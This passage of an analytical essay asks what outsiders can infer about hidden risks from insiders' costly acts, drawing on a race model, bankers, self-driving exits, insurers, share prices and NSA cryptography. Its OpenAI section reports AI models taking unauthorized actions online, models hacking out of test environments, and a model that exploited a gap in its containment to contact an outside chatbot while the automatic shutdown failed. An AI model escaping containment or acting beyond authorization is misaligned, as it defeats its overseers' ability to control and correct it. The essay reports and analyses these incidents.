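| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity usually raise the risk. Ignorance of the teams' capabilities lowers it, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. In one exception, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can make the race slightly safer because a weak and desperate team is less likely to win.

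In all three versions, the most capable team wins. It would also have won if every team had taken full precautions, so cutting corners adds danger without changing the winner.

### What corner-cutting can reveal

Suppose an outsider could see that five teams were each taking 40 percent of full precautions. If no team knew any team's capability, including its own, the outsider could work out that µ/*e* was 2, but not the separate values of µ and *e*. The teams might be bitter enemies (*e* = 1) with µ at 2, or half as hostile (*e* = 0.5) with µ at 1.

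The difference matters because µ is the closest thing in the model to technical difficulty. Full precautions lower every team's score by one point. When µ is small, that loss is large compared with the teams' differences in skill, as it would be if making the product safe took years. Corner-cutting can therefore mean that safety is hard to achieve or that the rivals can't bear to lose to each other.

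Corner-cutting reveals even less about how dangerous the technology is. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team with no precautions always causes a disaster. Suppose instead that it does so with probability *d*, and that every team knows *d*. Balancing gains and costs as before, teams that don't know anyone's capability drop all precautions whenever *d* is below

*en* / (*en* + µ)

With five teams, full enmity and µ at 2, the limit is 71 percent. The teams behave the same whether carelessness carries a 5 percent or a 70 percent chance of disaster, so their behavior has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those two possibilities. With two teams, the limit falls to 50 percent.

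If the teams are racing without precautions, they probably don't think disaster is nearly certain, which slightly supports the argument that insiders would stop if the danger were that great. But the race doesn't rule out a 20 percent chance of disaster.

Unlike these teams, real companies can quit, and they can make agreements, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest as a way out. Companies also know more about themselves than the AI researchers of 2013 did, who had little idea how hard the problem was, but they still hide a lot from one another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside review of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

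### Charles Prince keeps dancing

Bankers before the financial crisis show that people can see a risk and race anyway. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the Financial Times that things would get complicated when the music stopped. But "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance," he said, adding that Citigroup was still dancing.

Prince was talking about loans for corporate buyouts, which banks were making on increasingly easy terms. The market for them stopped functioning within weeks. He later told the commission investigating the crisis that no single bank could credibly have backed out of this lending. A bank that had stopped two years earlier would have lost fees and clients long before anyone could see that it was right to stop.

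An outsider who saw Citigroup lending freely could not have inferred that its chief executive, Charles Prince, thought the loans were safe, because he would probably have made them either way. His request for restraint was more informative. Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, recalls in his memoir *On the Brink* that Prince asked that summer whether regulators could order the banks to stop taking such risks. Prince would have had little reason to ask if he had been happy with the loans.

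Citigroup did not see the whole crisis coming. Its worst losses came from mortgage securities that its managers had thought almost free of risk, and Prince resigned over them that November. So the bank was expanding in one market despite a risk its chief executive recognized, and in another because its managers had missed the risk. The two expansions looked much the same from outside. Bankers' decisions about their own houses are better evidence of what they believed about mortgages.

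### What the self-driving exits showed

Companies that stay in a race reveal little about danger, but those that leave might seem to reveal more about how hard the problem is. Argo AI, a self-driving car company that Ford and Volkswagen funded, closed in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

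Driverless driving was clearly solvable enough for a large service, although many people took exits like these as a sign that it would not work. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week on city streets. The problem was not completely solved, since Waymo had paused its freeway rides that month after several cars entered a construction closure.

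The exits showed that the work cost more and took longer than the owners would accept. Ford said in 2016 that it would have driverless cars in commercial service by 2021. Missing that date was better evidence of difficulty than closing Argo, because it lets us compare a forecast with a result. Ford and General Motors moved their efforts to driver-assistance systems, which still need a person at the wheel but can earn money much sooner.

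General Motors attributed its exit to the time and money needed to expand, and also to an increasingly competitive robotaxi market. The second reason counts against the pessimistic reading, because a company that leaves because rivals are ahead gives outsiders some evidence that the thing can be done. Cruise also had troubles of its own. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had struck.

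An example with invented numbers shows how much a survivor can matter. Suppose 90 percent of programs would quit within ten years if driverless cars were out of reach, and 60 percent would quit even if they were feasible, because most owners run out of money or patience. One exit has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favor of "out of reach". Two independent exits have a ratio of 2.25, which raises an estimate from 50 percent to 69 percent. A third program that keeps going has a ratio of 0.25, which lowers the estimate to 36 percent. Real exits are less independent, since a nervous board may copy a competitor's decision.

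Once Waymo was carrying passengers in large numbers, outsiders could judge whether driverless taxis were feasible by looking at the rides instead of at which companies had quit. They couldn't tell from the rides alone whether the service could earn back what it had cost.

### OpenAI stops some of its training

A company that slows down without leaving the race gives outsiders a different kind of evidence. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it paused for two weeks and postponed a training run after the attack on Hugging Face. Both concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

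OpenAI warned on August 7 that Astra might have reached the critical level in the company's framework, at which a model can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. It added that Astra had not been involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over such concerns.

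Outsiders could see that the pauses set back OpenAI's research, but not by how much. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met stricter security rules. Altman said he still expected to release great new models soon, and that the slowdown would affect later ones. 杨 reported in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI continues to pause frontier model training") that executives gave no estimate of the delay. Mowshowitz concluded that the pauses were more than cheap talk, but conceded that a skeptic could reasonably expect them to amount to little.

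刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ("Slamming on the brakes, OpenAI pauses frontier model training for two weeks"), reports skeptics' suspicions that the pause was marketing, or that safety might become a standard excuse for disappointing training runs. OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time. Its revenue had grown 18 percent in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. That pressure makes a voluntary delay more expensive, but it also gives a company more reason to want an excuse for a disappointing run.

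A commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes suggests that OpenAI paused to protect itself, because no company wants to train models that regularly hack their way out of their test environments and expose it to lawsuits. This may well be true, but the pause is still evidence, because OpenAI would have this motive only if its models misbehaved. The pause would be weaker evidence if it were an excuse for a bad training run, since a company could use that excuse even if its models behaved well.

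Evidence from outside the company made that rival explanation less likely. In early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that recent models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a routine test. Altman also told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably behave as intended. He said no single event had led to the slowdown and it was not a sign of imminent disaster.

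In late September OpenAI paused again. An internal model trying to answer a research question had found a gap in the controls that kept it offline and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would never resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run with better alignment.

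A broken shutdown is an ordinary engineering fault. If it had been the only one, OpenAI could have repaired it and continued with the same model. Abandoning the model suggests the company also saw something wrong in how the model had learned to behave. That is closer to evidence of a hard problem, although planning a new run implies OpenAI thought it knew how to do better.

Outsiders learn most of this from the incident report, which would be just as informative if OpenAI had kept training. From the pause, they also learn that people who had seen the unpublished results as well were willing to accept a delay because of them.

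The pauses lend some support to the argument that insiders would stop, since OpenAI did stop some work when the evidence became bad enough. But it acted only after its models had attacked another company, and it released Astra in September. Suppose that a company with alarming results pauses 30 percent of the time, and one without them pauses 3 percent of the time (invented figures). A pause then has a likelihood ratio of 10, and would raise an estimate that the results are alarming from 20 percent to 71 percent. Carrying on has a likelihood ratio of 0.72, and would lower the estimate only to 15 percent. Carrying on would be even weaker evidence at a company that barely looks for trouble. Mowshowitz says that SpaceX, which now owns the Grok models, does not even have a safety team.

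### Calls for shared limits

In September, Altman told OpenAI staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A pause in training could have freed some of that power, so it would have been less of a sacrifice than it sounded.

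On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more detailed proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise the limits over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman also argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This claim is about the problem itself, so readers should judge it by its reasoning.

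Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Pachocki had earlier called for limits, as Stanciuc described in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026).

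Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay under the limit and keep making its models more capable. He also thinks the measure is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. His main objection is a good one, and an outsider can check it without knowing his motives.

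The table separates what the companies did from what they said.

| Date in 2026 | Conduct | Act or statement | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training and postpones its largest planned run | Act | Delay to later models and more monitoring |
| September | Altman raises a joint pause with staff | Statement | Very little |
| September | OpenAI pauses again and abandons a model | Act | More delay and the computing power already spent on the model |
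| November | Altman and Brockman propose agreed limits | Statement | Little until others accept |
| December | Kaplan publishes Anthropic's perplexity figures | Act | Some information given to rivals |

The November proposal is almost no evidence about how hard the technical problem is. A company that found the problem frightening would want limits on everyone, but so would a company that was falling behind or one that wanted to protect its lead. OpenAI already says in its published principles that it expects periods when serious safety problems must be solved before work continues, so the proposal is also less of a change than it appeared in the headlines.

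Anthropic gave up a little more by sharing Kaplan's figures than it would have by only making a statement, since companies rarely share such data. In the race model, letting rivals see each other's capabilities often makes a race more dangerous, but it could also help them reach an agreement and check that everyone was keeping to it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further, with figures on how much of the company's research AI performs and a plan, not yet carried out, to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

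The lack of an agreement so far does not prove that the companies are insincere. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for a slowdown helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, and Condon reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that President Trump has said the United States will not be "putting on brakes". Like Prince, a chief executive who wants everyone to slow down needs someone with the power to enforce it. A company could still give much stronger evidence on its own by stopping at one of these limits while a rival went past it.

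## How to read insurance, share prices and insiders' own money

A company risks little by saying that its product is safe, but an insurer that covers the product loses money if it isn't. Outsiders therefore look at what insurers will cover, what investors will pay for a company's shares, and what insiders do with their own savings. Such evidence has sometimes pointed to the right answer months before an official inquiry did, but at other times people with a lot to lose knew no more than anyone else.

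### When cost makes an act informative

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence explained why employers might pay more to people with degrees even if the degrees taught them nothing useful. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but employers can't tell them apart. A unit of schooling costs the less able workers 1 in effort and money, and the more able workers half as much.

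Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Those 1.5 units cost an abler worker 0.75 and a less able worker 1.5. Since the schooling raises pay by 1, only the abler workers get it, and employers can infer ability from a degree. If employers asked for only 0.8 units, everyone would find the schooling worth getting, and employers could no longer use a degree to tell the two groups apart.

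An act is therefore informative only if it costs more for those with something to hide. A promise to compensate everyone a product injures costs far more if the product is dangerous, whereas a $50 million campaign advertising the product's safety costs the same either way.

Even a costly act can mislead outsiders. The insider may not know the relevant facts, in which case the act shows only what they sincerely believe. Somebody else may bear the loss, as when a trader gambles with a bank's money and keeps the bonus. Or the insider may be acting for show. A chief executive who already holds $200 million of her company's shares might buy another $1 million worth after bad news. If the publicity raises the share price by half a percent, her existing shares gain $1 million in value, as much as she spent.

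### The hydrogen bomb's fuel

In the early 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, wanted to know which metal went into the new hydrogen bomb. A colleague who knew refused to tell him. Alchian looked up which companies produced the likely metals (lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium) and asked a broker for their share prices. Shares of the Lithium Corporation of America had climbed, while the others had not. He circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and the head of RAND made him withdraw it.

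The memo no longer exists, but *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) reconstructs the study from old newspapers. It takes the relevant test to be Castle Bravo on March 1, 1954, the first American test of a bomb fueled with solid lithium deuteride. The table uses the paper's prices.

| Company | Metal | Two months before the test | March 1954 | All of 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation | Lithium | +73% | +28% | +461% |
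| Beryllium Corporation | Beryllium | +10% | −5% | +64% |
| American Smelting & Refining | Thallium | +2% | +15% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | −12% | +20% | +62% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | | +5% | +2% | +43% |

Anyone choosing among the four metals from these prices would have chosen correctly. But the prices don't match Alchian's account. He remembered the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the test. In Newhard's record, they ended 1953 at $5.125 and did not pass $13 until three weeks after the test.

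Outsiders could also have found the answer more easily in the press. On January 28, 1954, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that lithium was "the key in making a new top-secret hydrogen bomb", and *Popular Science* had speculated about lithium in bombs in 1952. Investors also had ordinary reasons to buy the company's shares. Manufacturers wanted lithium for greases and ceramics, and the company's profit for the first nine months of 1953 was almost seven times that of a year earlier. Some investors may have had secret information, but the share prices don't prove it.

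More rigorous tests in *Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) support Alchian's finding, though the results depend somewhat on which months are used as the baseline for normal price movements. The paper focuses on late 1953, when Alchian says he did the work, and uses daily prices from newspapers he could have read.

The share price was a clue to what the government would buy, but a much poorer guide to whether the bomb would work, because the designers weren't sure themselves. As late as October 1953, Los Alamos was considering skipping the test of a second device, which used cheaper, unenriched lithium. When it was tested, that device produced three times the expected energy.

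### Morton Thiokol's shares on the day of the *Challenger* loss

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart at 11:39 a.m. on January 28, 1986. Four companies did most of the contract work on the shuttle. By the end of the day, shares of Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had fallen much further than those of the other three. In June, the presidential commission blamed a booster joint. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, examined the day's trades to see how investors had singled out Thiokol so quickly.

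| Company | Share of sales from NASA | Price change by 12:36 p.m. | Price change for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol (boosters) | 18% | −6.0% | −11.9% |
| Martin Marietta (fuel tank) | 11% | −8.1% | −3.3% |
| Rockwell (orbiter and main engines) | 12% | −1.8% | −2.5% |
| Lockheed (ground support) | 9% | −4.8% | −2.1% |

Maloney and Mulherin think that investors had identified Thiokol within minutes. Their main evidence is that the New York Stock Exchange had to halt trading in Thiokol at 11:52 because of a rush to sell, while the other three kept trading. The difference took longer to appear in prices. When trading in Thiokol resumed at 12:36, Martin Marietta's shares had fallen further, but Thiokol's kept falling during the afternoon while the others recovered. Blose, Bornkamp and colleagues (1996), in *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, claim only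 that investors had identified Thiokol within days.

A skeptical blog post, Information Transfer Economics' *efficient markets and challenger* (2016), points out that Thiokol depended on NASA for about twice as much of its revenue as the others did, so it would have suffered most from any long delay to the shuttle, whoever was at fault. Maloney and Mulherin had considered this and calculated that greater dependence on NASA would explain a fall of about 4.5 percent, which is less than half of the drop.

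They also estimated that the accident later cost Thiokol roughly $200 million, about as much as its shares lost in value that day. The match is less impressive than it looks, because some $150 million of the total is profit they assume Thiokol would have made on a later contract if it had not dropped out of the bidding.

Nobody has identified the informed sellers, if there were any. Maloney and Mulherin searched a database of insider trades and found none by Thiokol's people that day, but engineers and junior managers did not have to report theirs. Together, those who sold Thiokol shares between the accident and the trading halt avoided only about $114,000 in losses. Traders on the exchange floor may have telephoned experts or just guessed that the boosters were to blame. The next morning's *New York Times* reported fears of a leak in the fuel tank, so the boosters were not the only suspected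 cause.

The traders may also have been lucky, since there were only four companies to choose from. A random pick would have been right a quarter of the time, so a correct pick is at most four times as likely if the traders knew the cause as if they guessed. The size of the fall makes a pure guess less likely, but this is still only one case, and it became famous because the traders were right.

The period before the launch matters more to someone judging a technology that hasn't failed yet. Thiokol's engineers had worried about the O-rings for at least a year, and in October 1985 the company appealed for help at a meeting of automotive engineers. Maloney and Mulherin found no unusual trading or price movement on the days of earlier launches. The shares were slightly up on the morning of the accident.

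Even investors who knew about the danger might not have moved the price much. Suppose the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as NASA's working engineers thought, and that a loss would cut Thiokol's value by 12 percent. The expected cost of one launch was then 0.12 percent of the share price, about a fifteenth of the shares' typical daily move. A steady share price is therefore very weak evidence that a product is safe.

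### Cancer drugs before the results come out

A large trial of a cancer drug can make or ruin a small company, and doctors, statisticians and managers may learn the result before the public does. Rothenstein, Tomlinson and colleagues (2011), in *Company Stock Prices Before and After Public Announcements Related to Oncology Drugs*, looked for signs of insider trading. They compared companies that announced positive late-stage tr results (23 trials) with those that announced negative ones (36 trials) between 2000 and 2009.

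In the 120 trading days before the announcement, the shares rose by an average of 13.7 percent where the result was positive and fell by 0.7 percent where it was negative. If there were no difference between the groups, a gap this large would still appear about 9 percent of the time, so the finding does not meet the usual 5 percent standard. Rothenstein and colleagues then compared average prices in the first and second halves of the period and found a gap that would arise by chance only 3 percent of the time. But they chose this comparison after seeing the data, which makes it easier to find a pattern that isn't there. They found no significant difference before the FDA's decisions to approve or reject drugs.

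*Biotechnology stock prices before public announcements* (2000) also looked for insider trading, in this case at biotechnology companies in the 1990s, and according to a later review it found indirect evidence that the practice was common. But prices can also rise without a leak, because a good drug may already have done well in smaller trials and specialists who follow the field can buy the shares.

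Whatever the cause, the pattern is of little use for judging one drug, because individual companies' share prices varied so widely. By a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, a rise of more than 6.5 percent was only about 1.35 times as likely before a positive result as before a negative one. Of the 59 trials, 39 percent were positive, so seeing such a rise would increase an outsider's estimate of the chance that one of them would be positive from 39 percent to about 46 percent.

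Share prices still move when results appear, so investors don't learn everything in advance. *The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes* (Singh, Rocafort and colleagues, 2022) covers 13,807 trials. On the day of publication, shares rose by an average of 0.5 percent more than expected if a completed trial had met its main goals, and fell by an average of 2 percent more than expected if it had not. The movements were larger at young biotechnology companies than at big drug makers. *Stock Market Returns and Clinical Trial Results of Investigational Compounds* (Hwang, 2013), a smaller study of large companies, found that shares rose by a median of only 0.8 percent more than expected on the day a company announced a positive result. To infer a technical result from a share price, an outsider needs a company that depends on that one result. An outsider can infer little about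 a single AI model from the shares of a company that also sells advertising and cloud computing.

Prices can also jump when there is no news. A Sunday article in the *New York Times* about a possible cancer treatment sent shares in EntreMed from about $12 to $85 at the next opening, and they closed that day near $52. *Nature* and the *Times* itself had reported the same research more than five months earlier, according to the abstract reprinted in Alpha Architect's *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (2011), so the jump was not a sign of a new discovery.

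### Bankers who bought homes in the bubble

After American house prices collapsed in 2007 and 2008, many people concluded that bankers had known the mortgage business was rotten and kept quiet for the bonuses. Charles Prince of Citigroup did see danger in lending for corporate buyouts. What bankers believed about mortgages can be checked against their own home purchases and sales. A banker who expected a crash could sell a second home, or at least put off buying one, without telling an employer.

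*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used property records to track what three groups of people bought and sold from 2000 to 2010. The first group was 400 midlevel managers from the attendance list of a 2006 conference on securitization, the business of packaging loans into investments. Most were vice presidents or managing directors who worked on mortgages. The comparison groups were 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers, similar to the managers in age and location, who did not practice real estate law.

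The managers did not leave the housing market early. In each year from 2004 to 2006, their rate of selling homes without buying replacements was slightly lower than the analysts'. They also kept buying. In 2005 they made 12.1 purchases of second homes or more expensive replacements per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for analysts and 8.2 for lawyers. The gap with the analysts was unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap with the lawyers could have been.

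Over the whole period, the managers' return on their homes was 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts', after adjusting for age. Managers who sold mortgage investments did worse than those who bought them, the opposite of what one would expect if the sellers had known they were selling bad investments. In a preliminary version of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) also found that real estate lawyers did better with their homes than the managers did.

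Larger bonuses may explain some of the buying, since the managers' incomes rose faster than the analysts' during the boom. But Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the managers bought more cautiously relative to their incomes, as they would have if they had expected the boom to end. The study couldn't show whether managers had bet against housing in some other way, though such bets were difficult and expensive. The managers were also not subprime borrowers (people with poor credit), so their own home purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. And because the results are averages, a few managers may have seen the crash coming without the study detecting it.

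This weakens two common inferences from silence. The first is that housing was safe before the crash because mortgage bankers weren't leaving or sounding the alarm. Most of them apparently saw no danger, and if insiders would be equally calm with or without a bubble, their calm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way. The second, made after the crash, is that the silence was a cover-up. The homes suggest that for most managers it wasn't.

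Personal investments at AI companies have the same weakness. An engineer who keeps her savings in her employer's shares probably believes in the company, but she may be as wrong as the managers were. Owning shares is an especially poor test of whether someone expects an extreme disaster. An investor who expects a crash can sell now and spend the money afterwards, but one who expects AI to kill everyone would not be alive to spend it. Share prices could therefore stay high even if many shareholders took that danger seriously.

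### Why insurers would not fully cover reactors

In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability for an accident at a nuclear reactor at $560 million. Private insurers were willing to cover $60 million per reactor, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Opponents of nuclear power have often cited this as proof that reactors were unsafe. They argue that insurers judge risks for a living and lose money when they are wrong, so if they refused to cover reactors fully, they must have thought them too dangerous.

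Insurers had other reasons to refuse. They need a record of past losses to set a premium, and commercial nuclear power had none. The first large civilian power reactor in the United States, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, did not start up until that December. Insurers also depend on many separate claims of moderate size. They readily cover teenage drivers, who crash often, because the crashes don't all happen at once and no single one can ruin the company.

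In a March 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst reactor accident it considered could do up to $7 billion of property damage, though it thought such an accident very unlikely. If the chance were one in a million per year (an invented figure), the damage would average $7,000 a year, a trivial premium for a power company. But insurers that could raise only $60 million between them could not honestly sell cover for the full $7 billion at any price, because they couldn't have paid the claim.

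The reply is convincing about the probability of an accident. Insurers would have refused full cover whether that probability was one in a thousand or one in a million, so an outsider can't infer it from their refusal. The refusal does show that they could not rule out an enormous loss, but the Brookhaven study had already said so publicly and given reasons, so its readers had little more to learn from the insurers. The $60 million is some evidence that insurers did not expect frequent accidents, because it was an unusually large sum to risk on one site.

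The Act changed what outsiders could infer from later decisions to build reactors. Without a liability cap, a power company that built one would have risked everything it owned on the design's safety. With the cap, it could build the same reactor while being much less sure of its safety, because it would not have to pay the full cost of the worst accidents.

### What AI exclusions can show

Insurers began to pull back from AI in late 2025. In November the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some business policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to almost any use of AI by the customer. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusion. In January 2026 insurers gained the option of excluding generative AI from general liability cover, using new standard wording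 from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the American industry.

Munich Re, by contrast, has sold cover for the failure of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from chatbot errors through a start-up called Armilla. Some insurers want to exclude AI from policies whose premiums never took it into account, while others will cover it for a separate price after looking at the particular system, so insurers as a group have not declared AI uninsurable.

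The two replies about reactors apply here too. Insurers have few years of claims to base a premium on, and courts have not settled who pays when a chatbot gives ruinous advice. Insurers also fear many claims at once, because thousands of businesses may use the same model and a single fault could harm all of them on the same day. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not an error that caused thousands of losses at once.

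Insurers have excluded new risks before, with mixed results. In the late 1990s many of them excluded losses from the Year 2000 bug, a fault in how older software stored dates. Few serious failures followed, perhaps because companies had spent so much on repairs. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies until the government agreed to share the losses. They could have done so without thinking another attack of that size was likely, because a single one could bankrupt an insurer.

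Suppose, with invented numbers, that insurers exclude a new and widely shared technology 80 percent of the time if it is very dangerous and 60 percent of the time if it isn't. An exclusion then has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, which would raise an estimate of serious danger from 20 percent to 25 percent. The ratio may be even closer to 1 for the dangers that most worry AI researchers, because the exclusions mainly concern lawsuits against ordinary businesses over such things as false statements and bad advice. An insurer could want those exclusions whether or not anyone knows how to keep a very capable model under human control.

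Most insurers also haven't seen the AI companies' unpublished tests, so their caution can't reveal what those tests found. A decision by an insurer that had seen them would be much better evidence, especially if the insurer covered one company and turned down a close competitor for the same kind of product. The lack of loss records and the fear of simultaneous claims would apply to both companies, so they couldn't explain the different treatment.

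## A test with known answers: reading the NSA on codes

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and also advises American officials and their suppliers on which codes to use. Its mathematicians seldom publish, so they may know of a weakness years before anyone at a university finds it. But much of the agency's advice is public, and American secrets depend on it, so cryptographers have spent half a century searching it for hints about which codes are weak. In several cases the facts later came out, so we can check their guesses.

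### The changes to DES

In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher, a method of scrambling data with a secret key. The US government adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), after the NSA had reviewed the design. The final version had a shorter key than IBM had planned and new substitution tables, which replace one pattern of bits with another. Neither IBM nor the NSA would explain the tables, and many outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them for its own use.

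They were wrong about the tables. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new way to attack ciphers and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, revealed in 1994 that his team had known of the attack by 1974 and had built the tables to withstand it. IBM had kept quiet after talks with the NSA, because the same attack would have worked on many other ciphers.

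The critics were right that the 56-bit DES key was too short. Such a key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued in 1977 that an intelligence agency could afford a machine to try them all. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency had wanted only 48 bits and settled for 56. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

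So the NSA had made DES stronger against clever attacks and weaker against an expensive search through every key. Diffie and Hellman could support their worry about the search with arithmetic, but people who distrusted the tables had little evidence beyond the lack of an explanation for their design.

### The silent change to SHA

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and it fails if someone can produce two files with the same fingerprint. The NSA proposed the Secure Hash Algorithm in 1993. Two years later the agency made a small change to it without explaining what was wrong with the original, which cryptographers now call SHA-0.

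The obvious guess was that the agency had found an attack. About a decade later, outside researchers found fast ways to produce matching fingerprints in SHA-0 that did not work on the revised version, SHA-1. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) says the NSA had probably found the attack first and changed the design because of it.

This was a good inference even in 1995. Correcting a two-year-old standard is embarrassing and makes work for everyone who has adopted it, so an agency with no technical reason would probably have left it alone. But the change was evidence only about the old version. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same fingerprint under the new version, SHA-1.

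### The back door in Dual EC

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make secret keys. In the early 2000s the NSA developed Dual EC, a generator of such numbers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made it a standard. The generator used two constants that the NSA supplied without explanation. Anyone who knew a secret number connecting them could predict the generator's output, and nobody else could. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out this possibility in 2007.

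Other details looked odd. Dual EC was roughly a thousand times slower than the alternatives in the same standard. Users could generate their own constants by an open procedure, but government validation required the NSA's. An earlier patent application had described how a court could hold the secret number and release it to the government with a search warrant.

In *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that in such cases "you never really get absolute proof," so he looks for patterns of unlikely coincidences. The best argument for the NSA's innocence was that a back door in Dual EC seemed pointless, since the generator was so slow that hardly anyone would choose it. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had put a back door in the standard. That December, Reuters reported that the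 agency had secretly paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. Outsiders hadn't seen a motive because they didn't know about the payment.

The suspicion was correct, and it was better founded than the one about the DES tables. Shumow and Ferguson could show exactly how a back door would work. The NSA could also have easily removed the suspicion by choosing the constants publicly, much as Theranos could have compared its blood tests with an ordinary laboratory's.

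### Where the curve seeds came from

Elliptic curve cryptography protects data with a mathematical problem, based on a particular curve, that is easy to set and, as far as outsiders knew, very hard to solve. Around 1997 NSA mathematicians generated curves that NIST later adopted, including P-256 and P-384, where the number is the size in bits. They produced each curve by running a starting number, or seed, through the hash function SHA-1. Nobody could pick a weak curve first and then work back to a seed, but the NSA could have tried many seeds until one gave a weak curve. It never explained where the seeds came from.

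Koblitz and Menezes thought this very unlikely. Koblitz is one of the two inventors of elliptic curve cryptography, so he had some interest in defending it, but readers can check the arithmetic. There are about 2^249 usable curves of P-256's size. Suppose the NSA secretly knew how to break one in 2^40 of them, or about one in a trillion. Only about one seed in 2^8 gives a usable curve, so the NSA could have found a weak one by trying about 2^48 seeds. But there would then be about 2^209 weak curves, and outside researchers would have had to overlook that whole family for 18 years.

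In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a cleverer search that would have needed a family of only about 2^61 weak curves. Koblitz and Menezes admitted that they had overstated the difficulty, but replied that the search would still have taken at least 2^86 operations, almost certainly more than the NSA could manage in 1997.

According to the best available account, Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the seeds by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise." When he tried to reconstruct them, he had forgotten the words. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023) predicted that finding the source would severely undermine the theory of sabotage, which made this one of the few suspicions with a test stated in advance.

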